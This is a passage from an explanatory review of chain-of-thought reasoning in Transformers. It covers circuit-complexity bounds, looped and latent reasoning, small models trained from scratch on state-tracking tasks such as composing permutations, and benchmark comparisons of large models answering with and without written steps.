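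In this model, the chain must grow at least in proportion to n for majority (whether a list has more ones than zeros) and for triplet matching (whether two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of m). For graph reachability, it must grow with the number of edges. The proof constructs more than 2ᵃ different beginnings, so at least two have the same summary, and adds decoy tokens to them to use up all b choices. If the chain is short, there is room for enough decoys to do this at every step. The model then writes the same chain and gives the same answer in two cases where the answers should differ.

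Some problems need a chain of thought, but only a short one. In pointer chasing, each entry of a table gives the number of the next entry to visit, and the chain takes one token per hop, however long the table is.

The two models give different bounds for parity. Under the communication limit it needs no chain, because one bit can summarise the beginning of the text, but under hard attention it needs about n tokens. Majority needs about n tokens under the communication limit, although a single pass at log precision can compute it by averaging. So the bounds for these problems depend on the idealisation. Reachability is a safer example of a problem that needs a chain, because under both models the chain must grow with the number of edges.

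Tomlinson and colleagues also tested two deployed models, since superseded, on lists and graphs of size 5 to 101. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 soon fell to chance on majority, triplet matching and reachability as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and its token count grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and matching problems, but got only about 75% of the larger majority problems right.

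Linear growth fits the theory, but a model that goes through its input item by item without needing to would show the same pattern. Restricting the chain's length is a better test. When the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked for a written chain of exactly 50 or 100 words, the model recovered only part of the lost accuracy on matching and reachability. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect even at size 101. The range of sizes is narrow for testing a claim about growth rates, but the result suggests that the model's usual chains are much longer than necessary.

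### Deep models and short questions

All these bounds describe how requirements grow as problems get longer, but real models have dozens of layers and often get short questions. We can estimate how many cup swaps those layers can handle by combining the swaps in pairs, which forms a balanced tree.

This example adds two swaps to the six in the earlier one, first places 1 and 4 and then places 2 and 3, for a total of eight. Each string below shows the order in which cups that start as ABCDE would end up.

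| Round | What is left to combine |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1–3, 3–5, 2–4, 1–2, 2–5, 3–4, 1–4, 2–3 |
| 1 | CBEDA, DACBE, AEDCB, DCBAE |
| 2 | DCEBA, CDEAB |
| 3 | EBADC |

To combine CBEDA with DACBE, we read DACBE as an instruction. The cup in place 4 moves to place 1, the cup in place 1 moves to place 2, and so on. The result is DCEBA, the arrangement after the fourth swap in the written chain. Three rounds are enough for eight swaps. 64 swaps take six rounds, which leave 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 string. In general, n swaps take log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

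The tree reduces waiting by doing many combinations at the same time, although 64 swaps still take 63 combinations in total. This is possible because a layer can work out which of the 120 reorderings a stretch of swaps amounts to before it knows where the cups are.

A round takes more than one layer in a realistic Transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can run any finite-state machine on n symbols without a chain, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This gives 17 layers for 8 swaps and 29 for 64. A model with 32 layers can handle 64 swaps, and one with 80 layers 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which ignores the rounding.)

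Training can find solutions of about this depth. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers on lists of even reorderings of five objects and measured how many items into a list the best models stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers, and the fitted line predicts roughly 310 items for a 24-layer model. Width helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling the width of the vectors added only about seven items.

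A tree helps only if the problem can be split up. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, even a model whose number of layers grows as a power of log n can't evaluate arbitrary circuits, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel algorithm, which few theorists believe.

A model can solve graph reachability in few sequential steps by doubling the distance it covers at each step. Once it has computed which nodes are within 4 edges of each other, it can find those within 8 by checking every possible midpoint. Merrill and Sabharwal use this method to construct a Transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph of n nodes, so 32 layers can handle 128 nodes. But their construction uses a blank token for each combination of start, midpoint and end, which is about 2.1 million tokens for that graph.

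### Running the same layers again

A looped Transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block as many times as the question requires. It writes no tokens between loops, and every position keeps its full vector. Changing the number of loops changes the depth, even after training. In Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction, a block of eight layers runs ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, and nine more layers follow. For 64 swaps, that is 57 layers instead of 29, but the same weights work for lists of every length.

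Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, proved that a single layer, looped about log n times, can compose n elements of a group. They also proved that T loops can simulate T decoding steps, so loops are at least as powerful as the same number of written steps if decoding involves no randomness. The cups problem takes far fewer loops than written steps, because a model limited to about log n written steps remains within TC0.

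Looping a model's layers doesn't add storage. Saunshi and colleagues trained language models with up to a billion parameters and compared a 24-layer model with a 12-layer one that ran its layers twice. The looped model did better on mathematical word problems (34.3% against 29.3%), but worse on questions that test memorised facts (9.3% against 11.2%) and at predicting text. On synthetic addition of 32 three-digit numbers, one layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right, and the same layer without loops got none.

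### Keeping the steps as vectors

A latent chain of thought works more like ordinary decoding. The model feeds the vector it computed at the last position back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. The vector still goes from the top layer back to the bottom, so each latent step adds as much serial depth as a written one. A latent step can also carry more information. A vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 12,288 bits, while one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds less than 16.

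Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show how a model could use this room to search a graph. Each node v has its own vector uᵥ, at right angles to all the others. After c latent steps the model holds

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ uᵥ, summed over all nodes v in V_c,

where V_c is the set of nodes within c edges of the start. Suppose that S leads to A and B, A leads to a dead end, and B leads to the goal. After one step the vector is the sum of those for S, A and B, divided by √3. Attention then matches this vector against the list of edges, finds every edge that leaves S, A or B, and adds the nodes at the far ends. A feed-forward network removes noise and gives all the nodes equal weight again. The goal is now in the sum after two steps. A written chain would have had to name A or B, and come back if it picked A.

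For graphs up to a maximum size fixed in advance, two layers and D latent steps are enough if no shortest path is longer than D. The best known construction with written steps takes about n² steps for n nodes, but Zhu and colleagues did not prove that this many are necessary. The bounds from hard attention and BAPO don't establish this either, because the latent search reads many edges at once, which those models don't allow. The vectors must also have at least as many dimensions as the graph has nodes, since each node needs its own direction.

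In their experiment, a two-layer model with latent steps was nearly perfect on graphs with paths of three or four edges. Models using written chains scored about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers inspected the latent vectors and found that they did resemble sums over reachable nodes. The accuracy comparison is a bit unfair to written chains, because the training chains contained only the correct path. The model had to guess the right branch immediately and had no examples of writing down a dead end and turning back.

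*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) gives a more general comparison. In its constructions, a written chain computes one gate of a circuit per token, so the number of written steps depends on the circuit's size. A latent step or a loop can compute all the gates at one level together if the vectors are wide enough to hold them, so the number of latent steps or loops depends on the circuit's depth.

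The class TCᵏ allows circuits of depth (log n)ᵏ instead of constant depth. Xu and Sato proved that (log n)ᵏ loops or latent steps at log precision solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while the same number of written steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. To prove the limit on written steps, one can divide the chain into blocks of log n tokens and replace each block with a constant-depth circuit, as in the earlier argument about short chains. These results establish a gap only if TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ differ, which is unproven.

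They also trained models to multiply 64 elements of a group. A looped model was at chance with four loops and perfect with six, which is the number of rounds in the tree. A model with written steps was at chance with 16 steps and perfect with 32. Comparing six loops with 32 steps overstates the saving in computation, because a loop updates every position and a written step updates only one. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a written step take comparable time, since graphics processors can update the positions in parallel.

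Written chains have one proven advantage over latent chains, provided that some counting problems have good randomised approximations but no equally good deterministic ones. In that case, written chains can solve problems that latent chains of polynomial length can't. When a model samples its tokens, later steps can use the random results, so the chain can estimate how many solutions a formula has by trying random candidates. Latent steps in Xu and Sato's model are deterministic until the output, so they can't run randomised algorithms. The advantage comes from the randomness rather than the words, so a latent model given random numbers should have it too.

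### Which replacements add serial depth

For a list of n swaps, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Serial depth it adds | What n swaps take |
|---|---|---|
| Wider vectors | None | More than any polynomial width, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| Filler tokens | None | More than any polynomial number, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| More layers | One layer each, fixed before training | 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers |
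| Loops | One run of the block each | About log n loops |
| Latent steps | One forward pass each | About log n steps, with wide enough vectors |
| Written steps | One forward pass each | About n steps |

The cups example makes the methods in the middle of the table look better than they would in general, because swaps are easy to combine. Nobody knows a general way to evaluate an arbitrary deep circuit in a small number of rounds. A looped or latent model would therefore also need a great many passes on such a circuit, though it could still avoid generating a separate token for each gate.

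## Experiments with small Transformers trained from scratch

The proofs show that suitable weights exist. To test whether training can find them, researchers train a small Transformer from random weights on one artificial problem. They choose the number of layers, the length of the problems and the content of every training example. A computer generates the problems, so examples are plentiful and the correct value at every intermediate step is known. The models have no pretraining, so if a chain of thought helps, the benefit can't come from worked solutions in pretraining data.

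### Answers, chains and hints

Li and colleagues, who proved that one decoding step can simulate one circuit gate, also trained small Transformers on four problems. The first has a fast parallel solution, while complexity theorists and cryptographers believe the other three are inherently serial.

- Modular addition: add a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by 7 (or 2). The chain is the running total.
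- Permutation composition: combine a list of random reorderings of five objects. The chain gives the combined reordering so far, like the lines of the cup table.
- Iterated squaring: square a number again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a prime below 1,000. Starting from 2 with the prime 11, the chain is 4, 5, 3, 9, 4.
- Circuit evaluation: read a description of a Boolean circuit and find the output of the last gate. The chain goes through the gates and fills in their values.

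They trained separate models for different problem lengths and depths, and compared three kinds of training. For the cups, these would look as follows:

| Condition | What the model reads | What training asks it to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The swaps | The final arrangement |
| Hint | The swaps | The arrangement after each swap, at the position of that swap |
| Chain | The swaps and the arrangements written so far | The next arrangement, up to the final one |

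The hint condition tests whether chains help only because they give the learner more information. For 50 swaps, hint training supplies the same 50 arrangements as chain training. But the model never receives its own output as input, so it has no more serial depth than a model that answers directly. If the extra information accounted for the whole benefit, hint models should do as well as chain models.

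Hints always beat answers alone, so the information in them helps. On modular addition, shallow models with hints handled lists of reasonable length, although chains still did better on long ones. On the three serial problems, chains beat hints at every depth, and the gap was largest in models with few layers. Without a chain, accuracy on permutation composition was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With a chain, models solved the serial problems once they had more than a small number of layers, and a single layer was enough for iterated squaring.

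The chain models also faced a stricter test. To save computation, Li and colleagues fed in the correct chain instead of having the model write its own. They counted a problem as solved only if the model predicted every token of the chain correctly. In that case, the model would also write the same chain by itself if it always picked its most probable token. The model's overall accuracy on final answers when it writes chains this way is at least as high as this measure, because a chain with an error sometimes still ends in the right answer.

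Iterated squaring is the weakest of the three serial tests. Cryptographers believe there is no parallel shortcut when the divisor is the product of two suitable large primes. When the divisor is a small known prime, the values soon repeat, as they do after four steps in the example above, and a network could in principle exploit this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not meet the technical conditions.

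### Equations and edit distances

Feng and colleagues had made a similar comparison the year before, without hints. Two of their problems were the arithmetic expressions and linear equations from their proofs. The other two were textbook exercises in dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by solving small overlapping ones and storing the results. One exercise was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence. In 3 1 4 1 5, the longest increasing subsequences ending at each number have lengths 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3, and the largest of these is the answer. The other was edit distance, the lowest total weight of the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another.

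Each training set had a million examples. Three-layer models that wrote a chain were close to perfect on all four problems at every size tested. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with up to five layers. Adding layers usually helped them, and they did much worse on longer problems, as the serial account predicts. A correct chain for five equations in five unknowns is about 500 tokens long, and in these experiments the models had to write it one token at a time.

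This experiment had no hint condition, so it can't separate the effect of serial depth from that of information. It gives better evidence about the robustness of models trained on chains. When 30% of the arithmetic examples lacked a step and contained a wrong token, accuracy stayed above 95%. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

### A forward pass that could have learned more

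Hint training uses the same labels as chain training, but they are harder to learn from. To predict the arrangement after swap 60, a chain model only has to update the previous line, while a hint model has to work through all 60 swaps. Chain models could therefore score higher because a forward pass has too few layers to work through the swaps, or because the rule for updating a line is easier to learn. A low score without a chain doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

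Modular addition shows that the second reason can be enough on its own. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer models to add 15 to 25 numbers modulo n, a problem with a fast parallel solution. Training on answers alone failed, but training with a chain succeeded. The researchers then continued training the chain-trained models while gradually deleting the chain. Many of these models learned to answer directly with more than 95% accuracy, and some runs succeeded even with a single layer. So these networks could solve the problem in one pass, but answer-only training had not found the weights to do it. However, when the test lists were skewed towards particular totals, far fewer of these models stayed above 95% than of those that still wrote a chain.

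Transformers can exceed even the 20% on reorderings of five objects. In the state-tracking work discussed earlier, Belinda Li and colleagues used training much like the hint condition, requiring models to give the arrangement at every position in a list of 100 reorderings without writing out intermediate steps. Many learned to do this almost perfectly at lengths close to those in training. Most runs started from a pretrained model, but models with random weights often succeeded too. Their standard model, Pythia-160M, has 12 layers, more than the seven rounds needed to combine 100 reorderings in pairs. Part of the difference may also be that each reordering was a single token, whereas the models in the 2024 experiments had to assemble it from seven.

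The hint experiments still support the serial account, because chains helped most when the model had few layers and the problem was serial. But they don't show how much of the gap between models with and without chains at a given depth comes from actually having too few layers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A model can answer every question of the kind it trained on without having learned a method that carries over to new cases. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* with an invented world of 1,000 entities, which have attributes such as height or relations such as "works at". The training data contained every basic fact about all 1,000 entities, but its questions that require combining facts involved only 900. The test questions were about the other 100, so the model had seen all the facts it needed but had never practised combining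 them for these entities.

On the 900 familiar entities, 12-layer models answered every type of question perfectly, with or without a chain. On the other 100 they differed a great deal:

| Task | Accuracy on held-out entities, answer only | Accuracy on held-out entities, chain |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest or lowest of three | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three | 18% | 92% |
| Sort four | 4% | 83% |
| Follow two relations in a row | 0% | 100% |
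| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

The fourth task asks questions such as which city Alice's employer has its headquarters in. This takes two look-ups, and 12 layers are more than enough for that, so a lack of depth can't explain the score of zero. The chain probably helps because it writes down the employer, so the second look-up starts from a token at the bottom of the network, as it does for the basic facts in training. Without the chain, the model has to look up the second fact in its upper layers, and training never required those layers to store that fact for held-out entities.

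In the last task, 93% of the chains for held-out entities contained the right candidates for each condition, but the model then nearly always failed to pick out the entity common to both lists. A chain splits a problem into steps, but the model still has to learn each step. Pengmei and colleagues tried several chain formats, and none helped.

They also followed accuracy on the held-out entities throughout training. It stayed low for a long time and then rose quickly, and they fitted this with the curve

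Acc(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k·(log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀))),

where t is the number of training steps, L the final accuracy, t₀ the step at which accuracy is half of L, and k the steepness. For chain models that sorted three entities, t₀ was about 86,000 steps, and it fell to 55,000 with 3.5 times as many practice questions. Sorting five entities instead of three, with the larger number of questions, raised t₀ to 118,000 and lowered L from 91% to 80%. Models without a chain never took off on sorting in the 200,000 steps of training.

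Pengmei and colleagues compare a chain to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction by replacing one high energy barrier with several low ones, but nobody has measured the barriers separately from the learning curves they are meant to explain. For the hardest sorting task with the fewest questions, the fitted t₀ is 200,000, the step at which training stopped, so the final accuracy of 74% in that fit is an extrapolation.

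The same curves show that, midway through training, chain models often gave the right answer after a wrong chain. This mismatch later shrank, and it was larger for harder tasks. Scoring explains part of it for sorting, because a partly correct order earned partial credit when the answer was scored alone but not when it was scored together with the chain. But the mismatch also appeared when models picked the highest or lowest entity, where scoring does not have this problem. A model that has not trained long enough may therefore write chains that have little to do with its answers.

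### Fewer steps in the chain

Unfamiliar lengths cause the same trouble as unfamiliar entities. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, trained six-layer models to find the longest increasing subsequence in lists of 4 and 16 numbers, then tested them on lists of 10. Accuracy fell from 97% on the training lengths to 14% on the new one for answer-only models, and from 99.5% to 75% for chain models. On a second task, counting the ways to cross a row of squares when some are forbidden, answer-only accuracy fell from 83% to 21% and chain accuracy from 100% to 81%. Chain models were again graded more strictly, because their intermediate values also had to be right.

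In both tasks, the new length lies between the two training lengths, so the models didn't have to extrapolate to longer or shorter problems. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the errors either, since answer-only models trained on ten million examples still got only about 30% right at the new lengths.

Wang and colleagues varied how detailed the training chains were by keeping each step with a probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 100%. The more steps they kept, the better the models did at new lengths. With only 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, models trained on full chains reached 55% to 75%, while those trained on chains with fewer steps stayed below 40%.

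Deleting steps at random makes a chain both coarser and unpredictable, because the model can't tell from the question which steps the next line will leave out. Coarse chains that skip steps in a regular pattern may be less harmful, as they were for Amiri and colleagues' small models on parity. But Wang and colleagues report that removing a fixed portion of the steps also hurt accuracy at new lengths in preliminary runs. The maximum step size presumably depends on how much a model can learn to do in one forward pass.

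### Looking for the arrangement inside the model

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined how small 12-layer models that had learned to write such chains get from one line to the next, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. Their main task uses the 60 arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. They used activation patching, replacing the output of one component at a time with its output on a different problem and checking whether the next token changed. Feed-forward networks mattered most, mainly the one in the first layer at the position of the current instruction and those in the last few layers at the end of the chain. Certain attention heads carried the current instruction to the latest arrangement.

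The latest arrangement and the current instruction can be paired in 60 × 60 = 3,600 ways, and exactly 60 of these pairs produce each arrangement. Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of the neurons in the last feed-forward network to a particular resulting arrangement. About 15% were active on exactly the 60 pairs that produce their arrangement. Two problems that led to the same arrangement activated nearly the same neurons, while problems that led to different arrangements activated sets with almost no overlap. The network has in effect learned the transition table of a finite-state machine, and it looks up one entry per line.

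If so, the model should need only the last line of its chain. Errors in older lines made almost no difference, but an error in the last line cut accuracy on the next arrangement to 1.7%. A model that relied entirely on the last line would also score near zero, because in this problem a wrong arrangement always leads to a wrong next one.

That reliance depends on the training data. After training on chains with errors in the latest line, models gave the correct next arrangement 89.6% of the time despite the error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models recover the true arrangement from the vectors that led to the faulty token, since those vectors remain available to later positions through attention. In another variant, the training chains skipped lines at random. The researchers could read off the next three arrangements from a single position, with later arrangements appearing in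 deeper layers. A model can thus learn to compute up to three transitions in one pass when it is trained on chains that require it.

Belinda Li and colleagues found different algorithms in their models, which did not write a chain. Some models combined the list in a tree. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the arrangements, and then used a tree-like procedure to identify the correct one among those remaining. Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned. Models that used the odd-or-even shortcut usually began to fail at shorter lengths than the tree models did. A chain therefore changes the algorithm that training finds, from a tree that has to fit into the layers to a table that the model uses repeatedly.

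The table does not work at every length, though. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on lists of up to 20 instructions. The models wrote the whole chain correctly 99% of the time at length 20, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and never at 30. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, made no errors at any of these lengths. The transition rule is no harder at line 25 than at line 5, so the models probably struggle to find the right instruction in a list longer than those they were trained on.

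### What the toy tasks leave out

In all these experiments, people had already worked out the right steps, including that the model should track arrangements and how much it should write on each line. The steps were also uniform, and each had a single correct form. Wang and colleagues note that there is no known way to measure how fine the steps are in ordinary prose, so their result doesn't directly show how detailed a written explanation should be.

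Failures are hard to generalise from because they depend so much on the training recipe. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), Transformers with 275 million parameters learned to give the values of several variables after 8 to 256 assignments, without a chain of thought. When the assignments included swaps, the models did not fully learn even the lengths they trained on. Yet the smaller Pythia-160M learned to combine 100 reorderings when trained with a label at every position.

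Pretraining adds influences that toy models can't have. The same benchmark presents identical problems to pretrained models in six formats. Small pretrained models were close to perfect on the easiest problems in one format but close to chance when the same problems described changes to cells in a spreadsheet. Serial structure alone therefore doesn't predict what a pretrained model will get right. Success on short lists doesn't reliably predict success on long ones either. Current commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, fell to chance on problems with swaps when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

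Toy experiments also can't show how many real questions resemble the cups, where changing any one step changes the outcome. For Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, the same researchers counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. Many functions were sensitive to changes at nearly every step, and many others at hardly any.

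## Comparisons of large models with and without written steps

Researchers can find out how many real questions resemble the cups by giving a large pretrained model the same questions with and without a chain of thought and comparing the scores. The comparison is difficult because the result depends on how the model was trained to answer and on whether it stops writing steps when told to.

### Prompting in 2022

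In the experiments that named the technique, Wei and colleagues compared their worked examples with standard prompting, in which the examples gave only the answers. Among their tests was GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompting | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
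| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without written steps on word problems that needed a single operation, but written steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7% on problems from the same collection that needed several. On CommonsenseQA, which has questions such as where to go to find people, written steps raised PaLM's score by less than two points and lowered GPT-3's by six.

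Small models wrote fluent chains that made no sense, and dividing a problem into steps doesn't help a model that gets the individual steps wrong. Even the middle-sized PaLM, asked how many 6-inch pieces one can cut from 4 feet of wire, multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong chains from the middle-sized model and attributed 20 to misunderstanding and 18 to a missing step.

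Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used no worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then gave the model the question and its own response, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On tracking three shuffled objects, a task similar to the cups, accuracy rose from 31.3%, about what guessing gives, to 52.4%. There was again no real gain on commonsense questions.

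Some of the gains in that paper are inflated, though, because the scores for direct answers were too low. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after four people may have flipped it, written steps raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%. The answer is yes or no, so 12.8% is far worse than guessing. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the direct answer with the plain phrase "The answer is", the model scored 53.8%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the same change raised direct answering from 12.7% to 54.3%, and the steps no longer helped. The gains in arithmetic were still large after the change.

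### Answering directly has become harder to test

The finding about small models no longer holds. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the smallest PaLM. Llama scored 13.8% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 73.6% when it wrote out intermediate steps, so parameter count was not the obstacle. Kurtulush suggests that instruction training made the difference, and experiments with worked solutions test this more directly.

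Reasoning models such as o1 and its successors write a chain by default, so the condition without steps now takes effort to set up. Many developers offer a switch that turns "thinking" off, but the model may still write steps in its visible answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, fell from 92.8% to 51.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems when thinking was turned off. The responses still seem to have averaged about 500 tokens, enough for a short chain. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites several reports of models that keep reasoning after being told to answer directly.

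Another option is to compare two versions of a model. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) did this on five recall and state-tracking tasks, and the "Think" versions consistently beat the "Instruct" versions, often by a wide margin. But the two versions were trained differently, so the gap isn't due to the written steps alone. Strictly limiting output length gives a cleaner comparison, but it can put a model in a situation that was rare in its training.

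### The equals sign

The most systematic comparison was published just before reasoning models became widespread. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) screened all 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories combined, accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it.

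Published comparisons may favour tasks on which the method works, so the group also ran its own, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and found the same pattern. Written steps raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K but made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. Of the 182 pairings of a model with a dataset outside mathematics and formal logic, 59 showed a statistically significant gain, nearly half of them on two broad exams, MMLU and its harder version MMLU Pro.

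MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Sprague and colleagues divided the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from chain of thought on MMLU, and chain of thought made almost no difference on the rest.

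An equals sign is a crude marker of whether a question needs calculation, and because it can come from the response, it partly sorts questions by how the model answered them. It still works better than subject headings would, since a question in economics or chemistry may or may not need a calculation. The researchers looked for a feature that would predict gains on the remaining questions and didn't find one.

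Later models seem to follow a similar pattern. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, as showing that extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. The benchmark also includes 72 domains in which extra reasoning brings little or no benefit, and answers to simple factual questions can even get worse.

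### Making a plan and carrying it out

A chain of thought for a word problem turns the story into a calculation and performs the calculation. Sprague and colleagues separated these two steps by having models first write a formal plan, either a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical formulas for logic puzzles.

In one question, Courtney counts 48 people, and Kelly thinks this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. After writing the plan, the model either gave the answer at once or worked through the plan step by step. In a third version, a Python interpreter or an automated theorem prover ran the plan instead.

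For many models and datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan step by step, especially in mathematics, and only a minor part came from having a plan and then answering at once. The outside program usually did better than either. Sprague and colleagues call a chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such a program. This ranking comes from tests of models from 2024 and earlier on fairly short problems.

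This is good evidence for the serial account. Writing a plan takes dozens of decoding steps but records no intermediate values, so the model still has to do the whole calculation in the few passes that produce the answer. If any relevant text were enough, the plan should have helped much more.

Planning can need written steps too, at least in weaker models. Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write only an equation before its answer. On GSM8K this was no better than direct answering (5.4% against 6.5%), though it helped on a collection with many one-step and two-step problems (50.1% against 43.2%). In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20-minute half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which mistakenly takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points. The equation happens to equal the correct total, 9, but LaMDA also miscalculated it and answered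 6. With a chain in words, it worked out 5 points for the second half and got the correct total.

### Accuracy against the number of steps

If serial depth is what matters, direct answering should get worse as problems need more steps, and answers with a chain should hold up. Kurtulush tested this on three open models from 2024 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For direct answers, he limited the output to 32 tokens on most tests and 64 on MATH, a set of competition problems. With a chain, the limit was 2,048. These are the percentages for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B:

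| Steps in the problem | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain | MATH, direct | MATH, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

The last GSM8K row covers only 14 problems, and the step counts for MATH are a rough guess from the number of equations. Still, the contrast between the tests is large. Across the three models, a chain of thought added 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics tests, but only 0 to 4.6 on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Replacing the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems left gains of 60 to 65 points, so memorised answers can't explain the result.

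Kurtulush labels the mathematics tests P-complete, which would make them among the hardest problems in P to solve in parallel, but this label doesn't make much sense for problems with at most eight steps. He takes his framework from a theorem about composing functions. He calculates that the theorem guarantees failure in these models only when prompts are longer than about 10^(10³⁴) tokens, so he treats it only as motivation.

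Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers, or eight for each step of an eight-step problem, which may well be enough for small numbers. The low scores are more likely because training never taught the layers to do one operation after another without writing anything down. Pengmei and colleagues' small models had similar difficulty looking up a second fact in their upper layers. Problems with more steps also tend to be longer and harder to understand, and the table doesn't separate these effects from the effect of serial depth.

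On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, chain of thought added 23.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter model but took away 28.7 points from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, a loss Kurtulush says he can't explain. The direct condition allowed 256 tokens here because a function doesn't fit into 32, so it was closer to writing code straight away than to answering in one pass. His breakdown of HumanEval by depth looks wrong, because its direct scores for the 32-billion-parameter model average about 16%, compared with 62.2% in his main results.

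### Three minutes without a chain

More recent models can do a surprising amount without written steps. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-relevant questions. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to keep the models from reasoning before they answered.

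To put such different questions on one scale, the researchers used the time that a person typically needs. For each model they fitted a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of that time. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of question that the model gets right half the time. Suppose that h is three minutes and b is 1. The model should then get 75% of one-minute questions right and 25% of nine-minute questions. A horizon of three minutes doesn't mean that the model itself takes three minutes, or that it reliably answers everything shorter.

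GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, though the wide interval makes the 2030 figure very uncertain.

For models that use a chain, the research organisation METR measured a doubling time of 182 days. The trends with and without a chain were similar until GPT-4 and then diverged. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. However, METR's figure is for software tasks that models work on as agents, so the two trends don't come from the same test.

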